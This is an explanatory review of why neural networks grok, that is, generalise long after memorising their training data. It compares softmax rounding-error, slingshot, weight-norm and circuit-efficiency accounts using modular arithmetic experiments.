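# Why neural networks generalise late: softmax rounding errors, weight norm and optimiser explanations of grokking

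## What delayed generalisation is and which quantities are in dispute

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs when some neural networks learn their training examples perfectly but do no better than guessing on unseen examples until much later in training. If training continues for thousands or even hundreds of thousands more steps, accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking* and named it after a verb Robert Heinlein coined in *Stranger in a Strange Land*. In most machine learning, accuracy on unseen data improves along with accuracy on the training data, and someone who saw a perfect training score and a flat test score would normally stop the run.

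Researchers still disagree about what causes delayed generalisation. Most explanations attribute it to the overall size of the weights, the size of the network's raw output scores, or the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. These quantities tend to change together during training, so an experiment that alters one usually alters the others.

### The standard experiment

The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p, in which the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are p squared pairs of inputs, or 12,769 for p = 113. Experimenters train the network on a random subset of these pairs and test it on the rest.

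Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, typically a list of zeros with a single 1, so the input doesn't show that 5 is next to 4. The network has to learn any such structure from the equations in its training set. Random guessing among 113 answers is correct just under 1 per cent of the time.

The networks are small, commonly either a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with one or two layers or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. Many later papers copy the setup from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113, about 3,800 equations, with all of them processed at every step. These networks soon fitted the training set, but test accuracy came close to 100 per cent only after around 10,000 steps.

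In such a run, the memorisation time is the step at which training accuracy becomes near perfect, the grokking time is the step at which test accuracy does, and the delay is the number of steps between them.

Nanda and colleagues also worked out what a network has learned once it generalises. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, uses trigonometric identities to add the two angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the sum. It does this at a handful of frequencies (five in the network they analysed). Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it. So the late rise in test accuracy reflects an algorithm for addition rather than a table of memorised answers.

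### What the 2022 experiments found

Power and colleagues used p = 97 and trained a two-layer transformer on addition and a range of other operations. Their best-known run used division, with half of all equations for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, their term for accuracy on the held-out equations, took close to a million steps to reach the same level, and they saw very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000. They had switched weight decay off for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The most famous example of grokking therefore used no explicit regularisation, although much of the later literature treats weight decay as essential.

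The delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues measured this on a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, which has 14,400 entries. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point removed from the training set raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. If that rate held over the five-point range, the network with the least data would need between five and eight times as many steps as the one with the most. Memorisation time hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, falling as the training set shrank, so nearly all the extra time came between memorisation and generalisation. With larger training sets the two accuracy curves ran much closer together, so studying a long delay requires a training set barely large enough for the network to generalise.

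Their evidence on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, concerns how much data a network needs to generalise, though people often read it as evidence about the length of the delay. They gave every run 100,000 steps and measured what share of the table a network needed in order to generalise within those steps. Weight decay more than halved the necessary data compared with most of the other changes they tried. Later experiments by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, and then by Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay makes the delay longer.

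At high shares of data, some generalisation came within the same budget without weight decay or added noise. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation in their setting. These results are compatible because the runs differed in data and length. The division run trained on half the table for a million steps, while the main runs of Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent for 40,000 steps. A 40,000-step run on the division task would have ended before it generalised. In this literature, "never generalises" always means "not within the budget", and separate evidence is needed to show whether a longer run would have helped.

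Regularisation isn't always enough to produce generalisation. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks failed to generalise within the training budget even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Power and colleagues tentatively suggested that random noise from training on small batches might push the network towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. In a preliminary test on the permutation task, networks in flatter regions tended to have higher validation accuracy (the rank correlation between sharpness and accuracy was about −0.8). But Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked even when trained on the whole training set at every step, so batch noise can't be necessary for grokking.

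### How growing scores lower the loss

For each input the network produces one raw score per possible answer, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on an example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The network predicts the answer with the largest logit.

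Take three classes, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and then double all three logits twice over.

| Logits for A, B, C | Probability of A | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

The network predicts A in every row. If A is correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss to about a third, and doubling them again cuts it to about an eighth of that, although the network has learned nothing new about the task. This happens because the loss depends only on the differences between the logits. On a correctly classified example, the right answer has the highest logit, so multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens the gap between it and every wrong answer. Once training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, this holds for the whole training set, so training can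 keep lowering the loss indefinitely just by scaling up the logits.

The same scaling raises the loss on an example that the network gets wrong, as the last column shows. This is one possible explanation for why validation loss in the division run rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Growing logits would be enough to produce such a rise on examples the network still answers wrongly.

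The logit scale is the typical length of the logit vector. The logit margin is the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others. Log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, and it behaves like a smooth version of the maximum. With a margin of $m$, the loss is exactly $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The margin is 0.69 in the first row above and 1.87 in the second.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit changes. It is $p_k$ for a wrong answer's logit and $p_y - 1$ for the correct answer's. Both approach zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer.

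### From weights to logits

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, in other words the length of the weights taken as one long vector. Its link to the logits is cleanest in a homogeneous network. By the definition that Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use, a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ is homogeneous of order $L$ if, for every input $x$ and every $c > 0$,

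$$f(c\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x).$$

An MLP without bias terms (constants added at each layer) meets this condition if it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Scaling all the weights by $c$ then multiplies the logits by $c$ once for each layer, so $L$ is the number of layers. With three layers of weights, increasing every weight by 26 per cent doubles the logits.

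In a homogeneous network, only the direction of the weight vector affects the predictions, and for a fixed direction the norm sets the logit scale. Weight norm and logit scale are still distinct, because two weight vectors with the same norm can point in different directions and produce logits of very different size. Networks with bias terms, and most transformers, are not exactly homogeneous. But Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that the last layer of every model they use is homogeneous, so larger weights in that layer always mean larger logits.

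Lyu and Li proved that under idealised gradient descent, the weight norm of a homogeneous network grows without limit once the training loss is low enough to guarantee a perfect fit. The norm grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is the training time. The logits scale as the norm to the power $L$, so they grow roughly as $\log t$. This growth is slow because the gradient, and therefore each step, shrinks as the loss falls. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, reached a training loss below $10^{-800}$ within 9,000 passes through the data.

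### Adam and two kinds of shrinkage

Most grokking experiments use an optimiser in which small gradients don't automatically mean small steps. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient, $m_t$, and one of its squared gradient, $v_t$. After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, which the hats below denote, each weight moves by

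$$-\alpha \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default. Leave $\epsilon$ aside for a moment, and multiplying every gradient by a thousand, or dividing it by a thousand, changes nothing: the factor appears above and below the line and cancels. A weight whose gradient is steady moves by about $\alpha$ per step however small that gradient is. So Adam removes much of the natural slowing that Lyu and Li describe, and logits can keep growing quickly after the training set is fitted.

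The constant $\epsilon$ limits this. For a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, the step is still 99 per cent of its full size, but it falls to half at $10^{-8}$ and about 1 per cent at $10^{-10}$. Gradients can fall into this range late in an unregularised run, and the choice of $\epsilon$, which makes little difference in most training, then starts to affect what the network does.

With Adam, the weight norm also affects the speed of learning. If the length of a step is roughly fixed, doubling the length of the weight vector roughly halves the angle through which the step turns it. In a homogeneous network, only a change in the vector's direction can change predictions.

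L2 regularisation and weight decay both hold the weight norm down. L2 regularisation adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, so every weight's gradient gains a term proportional to the weight. Weight decay leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With plain gradient descent, the two are equivalent once the coefficient is rescaled by the learning rate. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they are not equivalent with Adam. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the rest of the gradient, so L2 regularisation shrinks weights with a history of large gradients less than the others. The paper's variant, AdamW, applies the decay outside that division and shrinks all weights at the same rate. AdamW is the usual choice in grokking experiments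 with weight decay.

The effect of a given weight decay value $\lambda$ depends on the convention. In the paper by Loshchilov and Hutter, each step shrinks the weights by a factor of $1 - \lambda$, so a decay of 1 would erase them at every step. In the software library PyTorch, each step instead subtracts the learning rate times $\lambda$ times the weight (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*). The usual grokking settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, make sense only in this second convention, where they shrink the weights by 0.1 per cent per step. Without gradient updates, this would halve the weight norm in about 690 steps. A weight decay of 1 is a hundred times PyTorch's default of 0.01.

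### Why numbers near 1 are coarse

Computers store most of these quantities as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or roughly seven decimal digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring representable numbers grows with their size. Just above 1 the gap is $2^{-23}$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and just below 1 it is half that. Around $10^{-10}$ the gap is about $7 \times 10^{-18}$, roughly ten billion times smaller.

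A softmax output has entries at both ends of this range. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer a probability of $10^{-10}$ and the correct answer the rest. Float32 can represent $10^{-10}$ accurately, but it rounds the correct answer's probability, $1 - 10^{-10}$, to 1. The gradient for the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, is then exactly zero instead of $-10^{-10}$. Adam would have rescaled that small gradient into a step of useful size, but it can't rescale zero. Prieto and colleagues call one form of this error softmax collapse and argue that it is why unregularised networks stop short of generalising.

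### Three questions that need separate answers

Nanda and colleagues trained networks with strong weight decay. The networks generalised, but only after thousands of steps with a perfect training score and a poor test score. An explanation of this delay has to account for what happens during those steps, and it should predict how their number changes with the data, the weight decay and the learning rate. An obstacle that stops training altogether doesn't explain the delay, because these networks kept training until they generalised.

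Prieto and colleagues list as open problems both why generalisation is delayed and why it sometimes never happens without regularisation. Experiments can separate the two questions. If a change lets an unregularised network generalise after 50,000 steps where it previously failed, it has removed whatever was blocking generalisation, but the delay may remain. Any answer to the second question must also explain why, as in the 2022 division run, a network can generalise without weight decay given enough data and steps.

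Late in long training runs without regularisation, the training loss sometimes repeatedly jumps by a large factor and then recovers. Vimal Thilak and colleagues named this cycle the slingshot in 2022 and proposed it as a trigger for grokking under Adam. When a spike coincides with a rise in test accuracy, the spike could have caused the rise, or another change in the weights could have caused both. The spikes could come from the optimiser, from rounding errors in the loss, or from the two together, but evidence about their origin does not by itself show that they help a network generalise.

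## 2022: loss spikes under Adam as a proposed trigger

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues published the first explanation of grokking to focus on the optimiser, *The Slingshot Mechanism*, in June 2022. They reran the division task of Power and colleagues, again without weight decay, and found that validation accuracy tended to climb when repeated jumps in training loss, called slingshots, began. They suggested that these jumps, an instability of Adam, restrain the weights of an unregularised network much as weight decay does in a regularised one.

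### One slingshot cycle

They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on division modulo 97, using a learning rate of 0.001, Adam's default ε of $10^{-8}$ and batches of 512 equations. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

The most informative measurement was the norm of the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. Once the network fits the training set, this norm starts to grow quickly, while the training loss stays close to zero and the features barely change from one step to the next. Cross-entropy loss encourages this growth once every training answer is right. Then the growth stops abruptly, the training loss spikes, and the network gets some training equations wrong that it previously had right. While the norm stays level, the loss fluctuates and the features start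 changing again. Eventually the loss settles, the norm resumes its growth and the cycle repeats, typically several times in one run.

The best reason to think the spikes matter is that the features change mostly around them, and new features could raise test accuracy. The growth phase mostly scales up the last layer, which can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, so very little happens in that phase that could raise test accuracy. In runs with slingshots, the weights below the last layer also ended up pointing further from their initial direction than in runs without them. Thilak and colleagues chose the name because they pictured the spike as flinging the weights into a different region.

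### What happens when epsilon changes

Late in training the gradients are small enough for ε, the constant in Adam's denominator, to affect the updates. Thilak and colleagues therefore repeated the division run with different values of ε. Smaller values gave more slingshot cycles and earlier generalisation. At $10^{-5}$, the largest value in the sweep, the spikes vanished and the network showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 steps. Only runs with slingshots generalised in this sweep.

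They also trained the network on 18 datasets, covering seven arithmetic operations and varying the share of data used for training, and found both slingshots and generalisation on all of them. They concluded that without explicit regularisation, grokking happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots and is absent without them. The journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak and colleagues, 2024), softened "almost exclusively" to "predominantly".

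Even in the 2022 experiments, which varied ε across many tasks, some networks went through slingshots but never generalised, so a spike alone isn't enough to produce generalisation.

A bigger problem is that raising ε not only removes the spikes but also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are small. With ε at $10^{-5}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves a weight by a thousandth of the full step size, compared with half at the default ε. A network with a large ε therefore nearly stops learning once its gradients become small, and that alone might keep it from generalising.

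The same doubt applies to their comparison with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because SGD also slows down as the gradients shrink. They trained the division network with SGD and momentum for 1.5 million steps at three learning rates, and saw no slingshots and no generalisation.

### Spikes on images and synthetic data

Slingshots also occur outside modular arithmetic. Thilak and colleagues found them in several kinds of network trained without weight decay on small samples of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

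| Network | Training images | Optimiser | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer vision transformer | 1,000 | AdamW | Yes, five clear cycles |
| Convolutional network | 200 | AdamW | Yes, with or without batch normalisation |
| Six-layer MLP | 200 | AdamW | Yes |
| Six-layer linear network | 200 | AdamW | Yes |
| Six-layer linear network | 200 | RMSProp | Yes |
| Six-layer linear network | 200 | Gradient descent | No |

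RMSProp, like Adam, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The linear network has no attention or activation functions, so the cycle can occur without them. The affected runs all use an adaptive optimiser and a cross-entropy loss.

These samples are too small to support any conclusion about generalisation. A vision transformer trained on 10,000 to 50,000 images usually reached its best test accuracy after the first slingshot, although in some settings it did so before. This is weak evidence that the spikes help, because checkpoints after the first slingshot also come later in training, and longer training may help for other reasons.

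They also built a synthetic task with eight classes and 256 training points in 128 dimensions, only three of which carried information about the class. The run with the best validation accuracy used an ε of $10^{-5}$ and had slingshots, so the value at which the spikes disappear depends on the task. Slingshots appeared on this task even when both of Adam's running averages were off, so that each gradient was divided only by its own current size.

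### The link to the edge of stability

Thilak and colleagues looked for the cause in the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. For a single weight $x$ with a bowl-shaped loss $\frac{1}{2}ax^2$, the curvature is $a$ and the gradient is $ax$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\mu$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \mu a$. The weight approaches the minimum if $a$ is below $2/\mu$, but overshoots it by more at every step if $a$ is above $2/\mu$. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks tends to increase the curvature to roughly this limit and then keep it nearby.

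An adaptive optimiser has a different limit. Thilak and colleagues used a simplified update that divides the gradient by its own size:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \mu \, \frac{a x_t}{|a x_t| + \epsilon}$$

Close to the minimum, the gradient is much smaller than ε. The denominator is then approximately ε, and the rule acts like gradient descent with a learning rate of $\mu/\epsilon$. It is certain to converge only if

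$$a < \frac{2\epsilon}{\mu}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 2,000. Under the adaptive rule, the limit is only 0.00002 at Adam's default ε, and 0.02 when ε is $10^{-5}$. On this account, a network trained with a small ε can settle only where the loss is extremely flat. Thilak and colleagues hypothesised that the last layer keeps growing until the curvature is too large, and the updates then become unstable and abruptly move the weights elsewhere. If so, a larger ε should remove the slingshots, and it did in the division sweep.

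They also measured the curvature along the direction of each update. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it peaked briefly whenever the last layer's norm stopped growing and levelled off. However, this timing doesn't show that high curvature comes first. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer, so it is almost zero when the network is confident and largest when $p$ is one half. Anything that suddenly makes the network less sure of its training answers can therefore raise the curvature, including a disturbance that curvature didn't cause.

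The simplified rule also omits the last layer's growth and the plateau, so it explains why updates might become unstable but not the whole cycle. Thilak and colleagues acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory, so they did not rigorously define a slingshot.

### Generalisation without spikes

Late generalisation doesn't require loss spikes. Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer transformers with weight decay grokked without slingshots. Their two-layer transformers had pronounced slingshots, so weight decay doesn't reliably prevent them.

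Thilak and colleagues had similar results when they added weight decay to the division task. The network reached high validation accuracy quickly and without a clear slingshot cycle. They describe the training as stable in the main text but report in the appendix that the loss remained unstable.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a central role for spikes. They rescaled the last layer's weights and input features to length 1, then divided the resulting logits by a fixed output temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, this removed the spikes on division, but the network still generalised late. On subtraction, the method also gave almost perfect validation accuracy, but instability returned very late in the run.

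None of this refutes the original claim, which covers only networks without explicit regularisation. A useful experiment would suppress the spikes directly in those networks. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) came close to this with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Clipping made the spikes smaller but never removed them completely, and the networks still generalised, but took longer. A low clipping threshold also changes training steps outside the spikes, so the slowdown may have little to do with the smaller spikes.

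### An early suspicion about rounding

A different explanation for the spikes was available by August 2022, two months after the slingshot paper. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) reported that their training code converted numbers to a higher precision before computing the loss. When they removed only this conversion, large spikes appeared in the loss.

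They traced this to the coarseness of float32 near 1, so the smallest nonzero loss this calculation can return is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Once the network has memorised its training set well enough, the loss on some examples rounds to zero. On their account, the gradient of that loss also rounds to zero, so these examples no longer constrain training, and the network's answers to them can get worse while it fits the remaining examples. The resulting gradient is misleading, and Adam's running averages preserve it for enough steps to produce a spike.

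In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues induced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. They speculated that the spikes come from the way adaptive optimisers handle gradients of very different sizes, and that rounding widens the differences by setting many gradients to zero. They still thought the spikes might help unregularised networks by acting as implicit regularisation that favours the simpler, generalising solution.

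Lowering the precision is a cleaner intervention than raising ε because it doesn't change the optimiser. It showed that rounding can produce slingshots in a network like the one Thilak and colleagues used, but not that rounding caused the ones they saw. One reason to doubt that it did is that they had found slingshots with Adam's averages turned off, so at least on their synthetic task, spikes could occur without the averages prolonging a bad gradient.

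The rounding error also looked too small to cause slingshots. A gradient of $10^{-7}$ on one example, averaged over the roughly 3,800 equations in the training set of Nanda and colleagues, comes to about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Adam's default ε is several hundred times larger, so it should suppress the error unless large activations magnify it or it accumulates over many examples and steps. But two 2026 preprints, *Grokking or Glitching?* and *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, traced slingshots to rounding in the loss.

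Rounding in the softmax may not explain every spike of this kind. *The slingshot helps with learning*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes slingshots on a parity task, where the network must tell whether the sum of a few chosen input bits is odd or even. The slingshots occurred with weight decay, and also with hinge loss, which contains no softmax.

In 2023 it was still unknown whether an unregularised network that generalised late would still do so without its spikes if nothing else changed. There was also no accepted explanation of why the last layer's norm stops growing after a spike, which Thilak and colleagues had listed as an open question. Based on their weight decay and normalisation runs, they suggested that keeping the weight norm from growing uncontrollably "may be the most important factor" in generalisation. If so, a slingshot helps only because it interrupts the growth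 of the weights, and weight decay can do the same sooner.

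## 2022 to 2023: weight norm and weight decay as the explanation

In October 2022, four months after the slingshot paper, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation of grokking that doesn't involve loss spikes. They argued that a network with overly large weights can fit its training set quickly but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights to a suitable size, so the delay is the time this shrinking takes.

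### Loss at each weight norm

Liu and colleagues first measured how well a network can perform at a given weight norm. They trained the same kind of network at many norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep each network's norm fixed, and compared the losses.

The training loss looks like an L when plotted against the weight norm. It is high when the weights are very small, because the network can't produce the required outputs, then drops to almost zero and stays there however large the weights become. The test loss looks like a U. It is high at small norms for the same reason, lowest in an intermediate range, and high again at large norms, where the network still fits its training examples but gets new ones wrong. Liu and colleagues call the intermediate range the Goldilocks zone.

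A network that starts with a norm above this zone soon finds weights of roughly the same norm that fit the training set. The training loss is close to zero at every norm along the bottom of the L, so it barely pushes the weights to shrink. Weight decay still shrinks them, but slowly, and the test loss falls only when the norm reaches the zone. A network that starts inside the zone should therefore learn the training and test examples together, while one that starts above it, with nothing to shrink its weights, should stay at its memorised solution.

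### Why the delay should scale as one over lambda

Under AdamW, weight decay multiplies the weight norm by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. If the gradient of the loss is negligible after memorisation, a norm that starts at $w_0$ follows

$$w(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t \, w_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t} \, w_0.$$

Setting this equal to $w_c$, the norm at which the network generalises, and solving for $t$ gives the delay:

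$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda} \ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. The starting norm matters much less because the delay grows only with its logarithm. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a network that starts at ten times the right norm needs about 2,300 steps, and one at a hundred times the right norm needs about 4,600. Cutting the weight decay to 0.1 raises the first figure to 23,000.

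Liu and colleagues tested the one-over-lambda relation in an appendix and found where it fails. The derivation ignores the gradient of the loss. This is reasonable for mean squared error, which penalises the squared distance between the outputs and fixed targets, because the gradient vanishes once they match. It is a weakness for cross-entropy, whose gradient keeps pushing the logits up while weight decay pulls the weights down.

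In the training runs of Nanda and colleagues, which used cross-entropy with the same learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, about 8,000 steps passed between the end of memorisation and the sudden fall in test loss. Over that many steps, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of about 3,000. The networks went on fitting their training set throughout, so the gradient must have restored most of what decay removed. Weaker decay may still lengthen the delay in proportion, as the formula implies, but the formula can't give the actual number of steps for such a network.

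### Creating the delay on images and removing it from arithmetic

Liu and colleagues induced grokking on MNIST, where it doesn't occur in ordinary training, by multiplying the network's initial weights by a constant and training on only 1,000 images with mean squared error. The network fitted the training images early and generalised much later. Enlarging the initial weights also delayed generalisation on two other tasks: classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and predicting the properties of small molecules in the QM9 dataset.

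These experiments showed that grokking isn't limited to arithmetic, but two details fit the explanation poorly. With cross-entropy on MNIST, the initial weights had to be 100 times their normal size. In a three-layer network without biases, that makes the initial logits a million times larger, so the extreme outputs could have caused the delay as easily as the large weights. The QM9 runs used no weight decay at all. The formula gives an infinite delay in that case, so something else must have moved those networks to a solution that generalised.

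Liu and colleagues also largely removed the delay in modular addition, where grokking normally occurs, by holding the weight norm constant during training. This is better evidence for the role of the norm than the MNIST runs because modular addition was the task that people were trying to explain. It does not show that generalisation requires one particular norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues later held the norm at a range of values in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), and their networks generalised at every value, but more slowly at higher ones.

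The jump in test accuracy is much more dramatic in arithmetic than on images, which Liu and colleagues attributed to representation learning. The pixels of a handwritten 7 already resemble those of other 7s, whereas in modular arithmetic the network must first learn how the symbols are related.

### Fourier features before the jump

The weight norm is a single number, so it is a poor measure of how the network's computation changes while test accuracy is flat. In January 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed much of this change by using the algorithm in the finished network to analyse earlier stages of training.

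At frequency $k$, the network's addition of angles gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big),$$

where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. Sine and cosine components like these are called Fourier features.

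Knowing the five frequencies let them separate the algorithm from memorisation at any point in training. They calculated a restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the logits. This loss is low if the algorithm works on its own. They also calculated an excluded loss on the training set by removing the five frequencies. This loss is low if the network can answer its training examples without the algorithm, which means it has memorised them.

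| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network builds the algorithm over roughly 8,000 steps, but the test loss hardly moves during this time because memorised components still contribute wrong scores on unseen inputs. The test loss drops once the network removes these components during clean-up. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly while the algorithm forms and then sharply during clean-up, which is why Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 preprint, also divides training into three phases and attributes the last, a slow clean-up, to weight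 decay alone.

The gradual change in the Fourier features is well supported, and the same phases appeared with four other random seeds. The evidence that weight decay helps form these features is weaker: the weights shrink at the same time, and networks with less decay take longer. The two loss measures also can't be used to forecast grokking, because computing them requires the frequencies that the network will eventually use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as typical of such measures, which researchers derive from the finished mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints.

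### Why the general solution costs less

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (September 2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues argued that training replaces the memorised solution, even though it already fits the training set, because the general solution achieves the same training loss with smaller weights. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce logits of the same size.

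Their simplified model has one memorising circuit and one generalising circuit, each with an adjustable strength. At strength 1, each circuit adds 1 to the correct logit on every training example. The generalising circuit does this with a weight norm of 1, and the memorising circuit with a norm of 2. On test examples, the generalising circuit still adds to the correct logit, but the memorising circuit adds to a wrong one.

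Raising a circuit's strength to $s$ multiplies its norm by $s^{1/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ plays the part of the number of layers. In their simulation $\kappa$ is 1.2, so the squared norm that weight decay penalises is

$$s_G^{5/3} + 4\,s_M^{5/3},$$

where $s_G$ and $s_M$ are the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits. Suppose the two strengths add up to 9 and there are 113 possible answers.

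| Memorising strength | Generalising strength | Squared norm | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 155.8 | 0.014 | 9.01 |
| 0 | 9 | 38.9 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 8 | 36.0 | 0.014 | 0.037 |

Training cross-entropy is the same in every row because it depends only on the total strength. The weight penalty differs between rows, and a network in the first row can cut it by more than three quarters by shifting strength from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. Test answers change from wrong to right when the generalising circuit becomes the stronger of the two, at a strength of 4.5, so a gradual shift can cause an abrupt jump in accuracy.

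Here, an eight-to-one split reaches a total of 9 with the smallest squared norm. Each circuit's squared norm grows faster than its strength, so a little memorisation adds little to the total norm. When $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the squared norm no longer grows faster than strength, and the solution with the smallest norm puts everything into the generalising circuit. With $\kappa = 3$, for example, the eight-to-one split has a squared norm of 8.0, compared with 4.3 for the generalising circuit alone.

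Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but a delay also requires the generalising circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated this by making each circuit's strength the product of two trainable numbers. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows learning. They started one of the generalising circuit's numbers at 0.005, compared with 1 for the memorising circuit. The generalising circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising one. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, and the delay vanished when they let both circuits learn at the same speed.

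The delay in this simulation comes from an assumption about learning speed. Varma and colleagues expected that in arithmetic tasks something other than large initial weights makes the general solution slow to learn, but they left the cause open. A later preprint, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), makes the same distinction. It credits them with explaining which solution wins, and addresses the separate problem of how long the transition lasts.

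### A critical amount of data

The efficiency account leads to predictions about the effect of training set size. A network that has memorised its data must store something new for almost every added example, so it needs larger weights to keep the same logits. The addition algorithm already gives the right answer on new examples, so the weight norm it needs shouldn't change. With very few examples, memorising should require a smaller weight norm than the algorithm does. The two solutions should require the same norm at some larger critical dataset size.

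Varma and colleagues separately tested how much weight norm the memorising and generalising solutions need, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random labels, which have no pattern to learn. To get networks that generalised, they trained on large shares of the addition table and kept those in which more than 95 per cent of the logit norm came from the kind of waves Nanda and colleagues had found. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not. The results varied a great deal between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

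If the critical size exists, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when training continues on a dataset below that size, even if the dataset contains no new examples. Varma and colleagues call this reversal of grokking "ungrokking". They trained networks on the full table until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply, often to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

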